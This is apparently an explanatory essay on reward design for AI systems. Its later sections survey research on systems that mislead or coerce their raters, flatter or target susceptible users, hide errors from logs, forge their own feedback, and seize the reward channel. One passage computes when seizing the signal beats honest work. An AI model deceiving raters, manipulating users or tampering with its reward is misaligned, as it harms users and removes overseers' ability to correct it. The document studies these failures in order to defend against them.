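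Anderson and colleagues describe the obstacle as credit assignment. The benefits come late and are hard to observe, so developers train on plentiful substitutes such as engagement. This is correct but incomplete, because even if a developer followed 10,000 users for ten years and then asked each of them how life had turned out, the answers could mislead. People get used to their circumstances, so someone whose life has narrowed may report being as content as someone whose life hasn't. The users also wouldn't know how their lives would have gone without the assistant.

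The developer could solve that last problem by assigning users to different assistants at random and comparing the groups. The comparison might show that one group had more pleasant days and the other had closer friendships and harder-won achievements. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about which group did better, and Anderson and colleagues deliberately avoid committing to one doctrine. Each group may also have come to value the kind of life its assistant encouraged, in which case both would give their own outcome a thumbs up.

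To find out which problem is keeping a system from improving, a designer can give careful raters the full records of some finished cases. If the raters agree on which cases turned out well and the system still doesn't improve, it lacks information. If they disagree, or change their answers when asked again, more efficient training won't help.

### Waiting, or measuring something earlier

The most direct solution is to wait for the result before giving the signal. This works for delays of weeks or months. Waiting ten years assumes that a judgment of what a system did then still applies to current systems and conditions, and it allows any harm to continue in the meantime. For longer delays, designers can study past decisions whose results are already known. They should also let some current projects finish, because every faster method needs completed cases to check it against.

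Economists and medical researchers have long used early measures in place of late outcomes. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index. The researcher uses older data, which include both the early measures and the long-term outcome, to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. The researcher then applies the formula to people in a new experiment, who have only early measures so far, and compares the predictions for those who got the treatment and those who didn't. In a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

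The method depends on three conditions. The experiment must assign the treatment randomly, or as good as randomly. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the early measures. And the measures must predict the outcome in the new group as they did in the old one.

An early measure of progress toward a long-term goal is dangerous to rely on when actions can affect the goal in ways the measure misses. In the late 1980s, doctors tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. They expected the drugs to save lives because these heartbeats predict sudden death. Two of the drugs suppressed the heartbeats, but patients who took them died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo, because the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

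Using an early measure as a reward makes it less likely to predict the long-term outcome, by Goodhart's law. Every policy that training tries is in effect a new treatment, and training favours the policies that raise the measure, however they do it. If the measure is users' progress towards their goals, an assistant can raise it by talking people into easier goals. Progress towards those goals would no longer predict what it predicted in the older data.

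*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) shows that an early measure can predict the final outcome poorly even when nobody has trained a system on it. In pairs of positions from eight strategy games, the position with the higher current score led to the worse final outcome 8% to 68% of the time, depending on the game. In Freeciv, where players build rival empires over many turns, this happened in 26% of pairs overall, but in 55% of pairs from the first tenth of the game and 8% from the last tenth. The score's correlation with the final score also fell as games got longer, from 0.81 in 60-turn games to 0.12 in 80-turn games.

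An early measure that works over one year may be nearly useless over two, and one validated on two-year outcomes may not predict twenty-year ones. The warning sign is a growing gap between predicted and actual outcomes in finished cases, especially for the policies that scored best on the measure.

### Rewarding a forecast

Raters can also predict the outcome, and the system's reward can be the probability of success they give. The advantage over a general thumbs up is that a forecast of whether a patient will be able to walk in five years concerns a fact, so someone else can decide how much being able to walk is worth.

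To encourage honest forecasts, a designer can penalise raters by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. Someone who believes that success is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. But the designer can't work out the penalty until the outcome is known, so a rater who expects to have left by then has little reason to try hard.

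Even careful forecasts of outcomes years ahead may be inaccurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of predictions from political experts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. A forecast about a plan can't be scored unless someone carries out the plan, so a designer who always picks the plan with the best forecast never learns how accurate the other forecasts were. To find out, the designer would sometimes have to pick a plan at random.

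Training on forecasts also favours overrated plans, just as it favours overrated answers. If raters gave each of 50 finished plans an 80% chance of success, about 40 should have succeeded. If far fewer succeeded among the plans the system favoured, but the raters' forecasts were accurate for plans in general, this suggests that training selected for overrated plans.

### Judging each step

If raters judge every step of a task, the system gets many judgments and learns which actions earned them. In the best-known test of this, published in 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 judgments of individual steps in a language model's solutions to math problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether the final answer was right. They then used each to pick the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each problem. The model trained on step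 labels picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the other.

The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so step labels may not explain the whole difference. A year earlier, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found that, on easier school problems, judging only the final answers led to about as many correct answers as judging each step, but the reasoning behind those answers was faulty more often.

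Mathematics suits the method because a step is valid or invalid whatever comes later. Few steps in a ten-year project can be judged without knowing what follows. Whether it was wise to hire a cautious director in the second year depends on what happens in the seventh, so anyone judging the hire when it is made is estimating the project's prospects. If the learner adds up these estimates as rewards, it may linger in promising positions, as the system on the ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge* did.

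A designer can reduce that risk by rewarding changes in the estimate instead of the estimate itself:

reward for a step = estimated prospects after it − estimated prospects before it

Without discounting, the rewards for a whole project then add up to the last estimate minus the first. A system that returns to where it began gets no net reward, and one that stays in a promising position gets no further reward. Once the project is over, the real result can replace the last estimate. But in a ten-year project, the system has to learn for most of the decade from estimates that nobody has checked.

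Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents and found that developers throughout the field create signals for individual steps, because they learn less from a single verdict as tasks get longer. Chen and colleagues warn that the training and testing signals may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then keep improving on both while getting no closer to the goal. To catch this, a designer needs some verdicts on final results from people who haven't seen the step scores.

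### Showing raters what happens next

Raters may judge better if they see the consequences before they answer, and when the real consequences are years away, a simulation can stand in for them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The true value to the customer was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if their purchase lacked the feature they required. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

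Under ordinary training, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. Ratings rose steadily while the true value fell below zero. In one case the chatbot claimed that two products had a very high screen resolution that neither had. When the customer gave the rating after seeing how the purchase turned out, the ratings and the true value rose together, and the chatbot admitted that no product met the requirement.

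A language model played the customers, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes in these experiments. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, who made better choices and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained on hindsight.

The method works because the simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. With ordinary feedback, the chatbot can get a better rating by making the customer too hopeful, but with hindsight the rater sees that the television lacks the feature, whatever the chatbot said earlier. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot still can't gain by distorting it. But it can gain by recommending whatever the simulation overrates. If the simulated televisions never break down, the chatbot will learn to recommend unreliable ones.

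Simulating the outcome of a purchase is also much easier than simulating ten years of someone's life. To show a rater what a career change leads to, the simulation would have to get the labour market, the person's health and many other things roughly right. A vivid but inaccurate simulation could mislead raters more than asking them to guess. Designers can test a simulator on past decisions, provided that it hasn't been trained on their outcomes.

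In a game, researchers can measure what a position leads to by playing it out. Liu, Che and colleagues saved Freeciv positions, had the game's built-in players finish each game several times, and averaged the final scores. They then trained a small language model on 10,800 pairs of positions to predict which one would end better. On new pairs where the position with the higher current score ended worse, the model was right 77.5% of the time. Five leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, were right only 26% to 34% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Warning them that scores can mislead raised this only to between 32% and 38%.

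The source of the labels mattered most. In a separate test with the same pairs, Liu, Che and colleagues trained one judge on labels from replayed outcomes and another on labels from a leading model. The first judge was right 61% of the time and the second 39%, close to the 33% accuracy of the model that supplied its labels.

The judge was less effective as a reward. When training covered the last 80 turns, using the judge raised the playing agent's final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for a reward based only on the end result. But early in a full 120-turn game, the judge could hardly tell good positions from bad. After all the training, agents averaged 23.2 points with end-of-game reward, 21.3 with the judge alone and 23.4 with the best mixture of the two, up from 7.4 for the untrained model. End-of-game reward alone therefore did almost as well as the best mixture, which is further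 evidence that systems can learn from sparse reward when they can play thousands of games. The experiment involved no human raters, and nobody had to judge whether a high Freeciv score is good.

### Goals beyond any rater's lifetime

For some goals, the people who train the system will never learn the final outcome. Nobody alive today will see whether a nuclear waste store stays sealed for 10,000 years, or whether a constitution still protects people in two centuries. Trainers therefore can't wait for the result or penalize forecasters who turn out to be wrong. A surrogate index needs older cases with known outcomes. The closest substitute is historical data, but it is hard to believe that early measures from the 1820s predict later outcomes in the same way as today's would.

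Raters could use a chain of predictions. Today's raters would predict how raters in 30 years will judge the situation, those raters would predict the judgment of the next group, and so on. Reinforcement learning often works like this, correcting each estimate towards the next, but it eventually receives real rewards that correct the estimates, and this chain does not. Even with honest raters, accuracy falls at each step. If each group's judgment has a correlation of 0.8 with the next group's, and is linked to later ones only through it, the correlation after five steps is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

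A designer can still check a relay by looking at how its estimates change. Good forecasters revise their estimates, but nobody should be able to predict whether they will go up or down. If one panel after another revises its estimate downwards, the earlier panels were too hopeful, and the designer can correct for that without knowing the final outcome. This check would not reveal a mistake that every panel shares.

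The relay also makes later people's approval the goal, and their values may differ from ours, partly because of what the system has done in the meantime. If people in 2200 don't miss wild forests because none of them has ever seen one, their contentment doesn't show that clearing the forests was right. Our disapproval doesn't settle the question either, since earlier generations would have disapproved of much that we consider progress.

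Raters can at least judge features of a decision that are visible today, such as whether later people could reverse it. For example, a waste store that engineers can reopen leaves more room for correction than one they can't. Raters can judge reversibility without waiting to see how the decision turns out, but they still have to decide how much present benefit to give up for it. They also can't treat it as good in every case, because some results, such as the eradication of smallpox, are meant to be permanent.

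## Keeping the system from influencing the people who judge it

Some of a rater's mistakes come from the system itself, and training can reinforce the behaviour that causes them. Suppose an assistant tries to book flights for 100 people and every booking fails. In 99 cases it says so and gets a thumbs down. In one case, by chance, it words its message so that the customer thinks the flight is booked, and it gets a thumbs up. Training makes that wording more likely, so it may appear five times in the next round and fifty in a later one.

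This can happen without anyone intending it. The assistant only has to mislead a rater by accident now and then, and receive a reward that depends on what the rater thinks. It doesn't need a plan or any idea of what the customer believes. A system that plans ahead can also look for ways of influencing raters that it has never tried.

### From a misleading pose to a threat

Everitt and Hutter give examples that differ in what the system acts on. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object gave the rater accurate information that was easy to misread. The system that planted stories in the rater's news feed changed the information itself. Two other imagined systems change the rater. One invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, and gives its supervisor unlimited access to it. The other implants false memories of a good deed for which the system is still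 owed a reward. In a milder example, a robot that can make paper clips more easily than pencils asks its supervisor a question phrased so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips".

When the household robot holds its owner's vinyl records hostage for maximum reward, the rater understands what is happening, and their preferences haven't changed. The robot also breaks some of the records if anyone comes too close or if the power from its charging outlet drops, which makes it hard to switch off.

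The owner presses thumbs up to avoid losing another record, and the encrypted link transmits the press accurately. The press reflects the owner's real preference between those two options, but it no longer indicates whether the robot has behaved well. Encryption stops the robot from forging a press but not from coercing the owner into making one. A better defence is to have someone the robot can't reach rate its behaviour from a recording. That rater depends on the recording, though, which brings back the problem of altered observations.

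Of these examples, only the robot hand actually happened. Making a threat probably takes more foresight than happening to choose words that work, so systems that learn by trial and error are more likely to mislead people than to threaten them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A system can mislead raters most easily about things they were never going to see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who sees part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever attempt seems better on that belief. Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it maximises the return the rater believes in:

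apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The last two terms are the average amounts by which the rater overrates and underrates what happened. If the policy that looks best and the policy that is best differ in both apparent and true return, the one that looks best has the higher apparent return and the lower true return. The rater must therefore overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for more overestimation that makes a policy look better, and "overjustification" for less underestimation at the expense of the true return. They prove that at least one of them must occur if the same events always look the same to the rater.

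In one example, an agent tries to install graphics software and can suppress error messages, and the rater reads only the log. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, an openly reported failure −5, a concealed failure −7, and not trying 0. Honest logging is then worth 2.5 on average, and suppressing errors is worth 1.5.

But an empty log could also mean that the agent never tried. If the rater thinks this 80% likely, an empty log seems to be worth −1.4, and suppressing errors seems to be worth

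0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.4) = 4.3

so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. Honesty pays only if the rater puts the chance of a concealed failure above about 71%.

Raters can also cause problems by being too suspicious. In another example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds. A rater who assumes that silence means the agent did nothing can teach it to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this form of overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work. The adviser learns more, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

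Designers could sometimes correct for what raters can't see if they knew exactly what raters assume about it. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard training never found the best policy, while a method given this knowledge found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth test, the method failed even with perfect knowledge of the rater. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's judgments reveal only an average of the values the rater places on the two cases. A reward that strongly favours suppression can therefore fit the judgments perfectly.

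### Learning that the learner can push

For people to correct a signal over time, the system has to keep learning what they want while it acts, which gives it some control over what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The answer settles the child's reward function. Success as a banker comes easily and brings a reward of 10, while success as a doctor brings 1.

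If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's actions do not change the reward function it should expect to learn, averaged over the possibilities.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it gets the reward if the other side wins instead. The process is unriggable because the chance that the program will be rewarded for a White win is one half whether or not it presses the switch. But the program will press the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

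A stronger condition rules this out. A learning process is uninfluenceable if what the agent learns from it depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions don't change. For example, if the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals the answer they share.

A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career turns out to be right:

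| | Value to a future banker | Value to a future doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But the child will become a banker after asking the mother and a doctor after asking the father, so the child compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that, for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to such a sacrifice.

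In a simulated version, the agent also learned to avoid asking. When both parents would have said "doctor", it stayed uncertain and went for the banker's money, for an expected reward of 4.9. By the reward for becoming a doctor, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9. A system trained on manual reward could also avoid raters whenever it expects an inconvenient answer.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note an hour from now can write the note itself. It gains nothing by forging the note if we instead tell it to maximise the reward that the person would have written had we never switched it on. But people have to define the process rigorously in advance, because a process they can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable. Designers who keep correcting the reward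 signal, as they need to when raters make mistakes, therefore also give the system a way to influence the learning process.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

An uninfluenceable process needs a fixed answer to find, but people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models a person's reward function as something that can change over time and that the system can influence, so the same event can be worth different amounts to the same person on different days. The paper shows that existing training methods may systematically encourage questionable influence in this setting.

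Suppose someone values an evening of reading at 5 and an evening of short videos at 2, but would value the videos at 9 after a few weeks of carefully chosen suggestions. A system that maximizes the person's latest ratings gains by making those suggestions, because they raise the best available rating from 5 to 9. Using the person's original preferences instead removes this incentive, since the videos would still count as only 2. But the same rule would stop the system from helping someone discover chamber music, and would hold a woman of forty to what she wanted at fifteen.

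Designers could instead ask how the person would have developed without the system, much as in the envelope example. But nobody can observe that, and this test gives no weight to changes the person is glad of. Accepting only changes that the person endorses both beforehand and afterwards seems more promising. That would keep out the videos if the reader doesn't want to be turned into a viewer. But people can't easily endorse in advance a taste they can't yet imagine, and a system that changes them gradually might get their consent at every step. Collecting more ratings won't settle which test to use, because the dispute is about which of the person's ratings to count.

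### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes for each. In the programming task, the model wrote a program. The researchers hired 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each, and the students could run their own tests. The correct verdicts came from people without a time limit in the reading task and from a full set of automatic tests in the programming task.

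Training on rewards meant to reflect human judgment barely changed how often the models were right. It changed people's judgments much more:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
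| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed every one of the students' tests, even when it failed more of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

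The study's claim that ordinary training causes this has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected its code and found that the program had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

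Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer language model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it was about 50% after the original training. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. This fits poorly with their statement that the missing text entirely explains that pattern, and suggests the choice of model or another change also mattered.

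They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human raters. The original training cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. The original team replies in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the post, that cutting long texts is common in training, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources.

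The original study therefore shows that people were easier to mislead after this training, but it doesn't show that well-run training has the same effect by default. The flawed setup is still relevant to human values, because a rater judging a plan for a health service is in much the same position as that reward model, evaluating a fluent argument without access to most of the facts.

### Targeting a susceptible minority

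Paid raters usually judge a system's conversations with other people, but when a chatbot's own users supply the ratings, it can adapt to the person who will judge it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small, safety-trained language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Carroll also worked on the rebuttal of Wen and colleagues' study, and the rebuttal accepts that training on user feedback creates a reason to mislead.

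In one setting, users asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking tool had returned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views. In a third, users talked about problems such as drug use and rewarded the model for encouraging the behaviour. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model found it only through random variation in its answers.

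Most people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated this setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by background notes, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the notes didn't call them gullible.

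Susceptible users are at risk even when most users aren't susceptible, because the model can earn the highest reward from each group by treating it differently. Averages across all users barely show the harm. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

The defences were unreliable. Williams and colleagues added standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety tests. When 2% of users were susceptible, tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Using a second AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the model trained with this filter stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking,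 which is harder to detect.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but someone checking it for a plan to do harm would usually have found a well-meaning justification instead.

All the users in this study were language models, mostly following instructions about what to reward. The results show that training can find and exploit a weakness that a few users have, but they don't show how many real people have it. They also give a reason to keep the system from learning who its raters are, because a system that knows nothing about its raters can increase its reward only through influence that works on them on average.

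### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Restoring the earlier version took 24 hours, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*.

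OpenAI attributes this partly to user ratings. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users, changed the model's memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

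Several checks before the release missed the problem, including tests on fixed sets of questions. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that their instructions concerned tone and style and didn't mention flattery. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results were favourable, and OpenAI released the update.

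That comparison was a weak check for this fault because it relied on thumbs up and thumbs down, users' preferences between answers, and how much they used the product. All three may improve when training has taught a model to please people in the moment. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI gave it less weight. The complaints may have come only after release because people enjoy a single flattering answer and notice the pattern only after about a week of them.

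OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily and give them more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. It later said that personal advice would become a more meaningful part of its safety work. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a quick thumbs up, but the system will have had months of conversation in which it could influence the people who report it.

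### Informing and manipulating

A system can change a rater's mind without manipulating them. If it shows a doctor a study she had missed, and she then approves its advice, her judgment has improved. Designers who prevented all influence on raters would also prevent explanations, so raters would know less about what they were judging.

Lang and colleagues say that an action informs the rater if it reduces overestimation or underestimation, and misleads the rater if it increases either. This test doesn't require knowing what the system intended, so it suits systems that may have no intentions. But an agent can inform the rater and still behave badly, for example by flooding its log with detail. Someone also has to know the truth to measure the rater's errors.

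A designer can approximate the correct verdict by giving some raters the full record and plenty of time. If the system's explanations inform people, hurried raters who read them should move towards the careful raters' verdicts. Wen and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing timed verdicts with correct ones. The designer can also have the system argue for answers known to be wrong. If raters accept these as readily as correct answers, the system's persuasiveness doesn't depend on being right. To check whether the system targets gullible users, the designer can present the same user twice, changing only the traits that suggest gullibility, as Williams and colleagues did.

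These tests work best on questions of fact. On questions of value, some people would say that false observations do no harm if they make the rater happy. Everitt and Hutter reply that many disagree and cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions.

One possible test for values is whether the influence would still work if the person knew exactly how the system was exerting it. Hidden flattery often fails this test, but the robot's threat passes, because a threat works only if its victim knows about it. Asking the owner again once the records are safe would expose the threat. It wouldn't expose a lasting change of preferences, because the owner may sincerely stand by the new judgment.

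## Protecting the channel that carries the signal

Raters give rewards by pressing a button, and software carries those rewards to the learning algorithm. A system that can change a reward on the way doesn't need to influence the raters, so the reward can be wrong even if nobody can fool or threaten them.

### Why a reward maximiser would take the signal

Hutter guessed that AIXI would not hack its reward because, like a drug user, it would die early and miss later reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau describe a similar agent that perceives everything through a "delusion box" it can program. The agent can set its reward to 1 and leave all other information unchanged, so unlike a drug user, it can still see dangers coming and reason about them.

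The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Ring and Orseau compare two values per step:

using the box: at least P × 1

not using it: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The second line favors honest work by assuming that it earns perfect rewards if there is no box. Even so, using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that earns 0.8 honestly will use the box by the time it is about 83% sure that the box is there.

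Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. The box gives a reward of 1 as long as the program stays the same. In a simplified case, they show that the best reward maximiser acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

Daniel Dewey similarly argued in 2011 that if people tie rewards to a goal they care about, a reward maximiser has a reason to pursue the goal only while doing so is the best way to get the reward. Bostrom added in 2014 that such a system would still have a reason to acquire resources after taking control of its signal, because it could use them to make an interruption less likely.

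A simple calculation shows why an interruption matters so much. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a step, the discount factor is 0.99, and a system that seizes the signal gets 1 a step until somebody stops it, and 0 after that:

| Course of action | Risk of losing control at each step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | none | 80 |
| Seizing the signal | 1% | 50 |
| Seizing the signal | 0.1% | 91 |
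| Seizing the signal | 0.01% | 99 |

The system earns more by working honestly if its hold on the reward signal would be weak. Seizing the signal becomes the better choice when the risk of losing it falls below about 0.25% per step, and the return keeps rising as that risk falls further. A system might therefore behave well for years because it couldn't yet keep control of the signal.

Everitt and Hutter prove that receiving the maximum reward at every step is optimal, however the system gets it, because no total can be higher. This holds even if the rater punishes tampering, because a punishment is a low reward, and a system that fully controls the signal never receives it. Punishment can still deter a system that might fail to take control. Suppose a system earns 0.8 at each step without tampering, and a failed attempt would reduce its reward to 0 from then on. Tampering is then worth trying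 only if the chance of securing a reward of 1 forever is above 80%.

A system that already gets the maximum reward for honest work gains nothing by tampering, so the theorem doesn't show that a reward maximiser always prefers to tamper. But raters who always gave the maximum would teach the system nothing. A useful signal has to leave room for a higher reward, and the system could also get that higher reward by taking control of the signal.

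### A city government that approves its own decisions

Everitt and Hutter imagine a city, AItopia, that puts an AI called AIgov in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Citizens send feedback through a website, and AIgov uses that feedback to learn what they want. Someone who thinks the schools need more money can say so with a click instead of waiting for the next election.

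While trying out improvements to the website, AIgov discovers that it can submit unlimited preferences itself. Soon it approves everything it does, including submitting these approvals. If 20,000 citizens each send one preference a week and AIgov sends one a second, only about 3% of the data comes from people.

AIgov influences its reward only indirectly, by adding false data to the record from which a reward model learns. The model then works as designed. AIgov didn't need a plan to begin with, since it found this opportunity during legitimate work on the website. Everitt and Hutter give a more abstract example of the same loop, in which an action adds data that assigns the maximum reward to repeating the action. Once the system has tried this action, it may never stop repeating it.

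The feedback record needs more protection than the system's own sensors. If a system fools only its sensors, people can still report that things are going badly, and the reward model learns to give a lower reward. The system must then do something useful or find another trick. But if it also controls the record of those reports, people have no way to correct the system.

Ordinary security would stop AIgov's first method. The city could require a verified account for each vote and deny AIgov permission to write to the database or change the website that feeds it. Barring changes to the website would also stop AIgov from improving it, which was useful work. A capable governor would still have other routes, such as controlling the power supply to the building where the votes are stored.

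### When the data can't reveal the corruption

Dewey proposed that a system should learn what its goal is, using rewards as evidence. A robot designed this way would have no reason to seek false rewards for their own sake. It would ignore any reward it identified as false, but it would still have to tell false rewards from true ones.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show how hard this can be. In their model, each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C that may alter it:

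observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

In most states, C leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns any true reward there into an observed reward of 1. The model covers bugs, deceived raters and deliberate hijacking.

The measure of performance here is regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the truth. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss across all the worlds the designer considers possible.

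Suppose every ordinary state pays a true reward of 0.8, and a state X shows a reward of 1.0. In the first world, X really is worth 1.0. In the second, it is worth 0 and a fault in the channel hides this. The system can stay in whichever state it likes, and loses the following amount at each step:

| | X is worth 1.0 | X is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from X | 0.2 | 0 |
| Stay in X | 0 | 0.8 |

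The system's observations are identical in both worlds, so it cannot learn from its rewards which row to choose. Even if it visits X a million times, it will read 1.0 every time in either world.

Bayesian learning doesn't help. Bayes' rule weights each world by how likely the observed data would be in it, and the data are equally likely in both. A system that began 90% sure that X was genuine is still 90% sure after its millionth visit. It expects 0.9 from X and 0.8 elsewhere, so it stays in X, and in the second world it loses 0.8 a step forever. A system that began 70% sure stays away forever, and loses 0.2 a step if X was genuine. Spending a fifth of its time in X would limit the loss to 0.16 a step in either world, but the system still couldn't tell which world it was in.

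Everitt and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to match, so the observations stay the same. A policy that earns 90 over 100 steps in one world earns 10 in the other. Its regrets in the two worlds add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

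If corruption can take any form, however, the system can learn nothing from rewards about what people want, so the theorem is hardly surprising. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that should make the task easy. They assume that designers have made some states safe from corruption and that only a few of the others are corrupt. They also assume that the system can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards.

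Even then, an agent that maximises observed reward and one that uses it as evidence of the true reward can both do almost as badly as possible in some worlds. With 100 risky states, each agent can lose 0.99 a step. Whichever state the second agent settles on, there is a possible world with the same observed rewards and only two corrupt states in which its chosen state is among the worst and the state showing the lowest reward is actually the best.

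These are worst cases. An engineer who knows about water and electronics would suspect a short circuit if a robot collected perfect rewards in the shower. A system with the same knowledge could start with the same suspicion. But this knowledge doesn't come from the reward signal, so a designer who relies on it has to be sure that the system has it and uses it. Feedback about X that the system receives elsewhere could also settle whether the reward is corrupt, which is the idea behind decoupled feedback.

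### Mistaking the message for the goal

People give a reward to tell an agent that something in the world is satisfactory. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may instead conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

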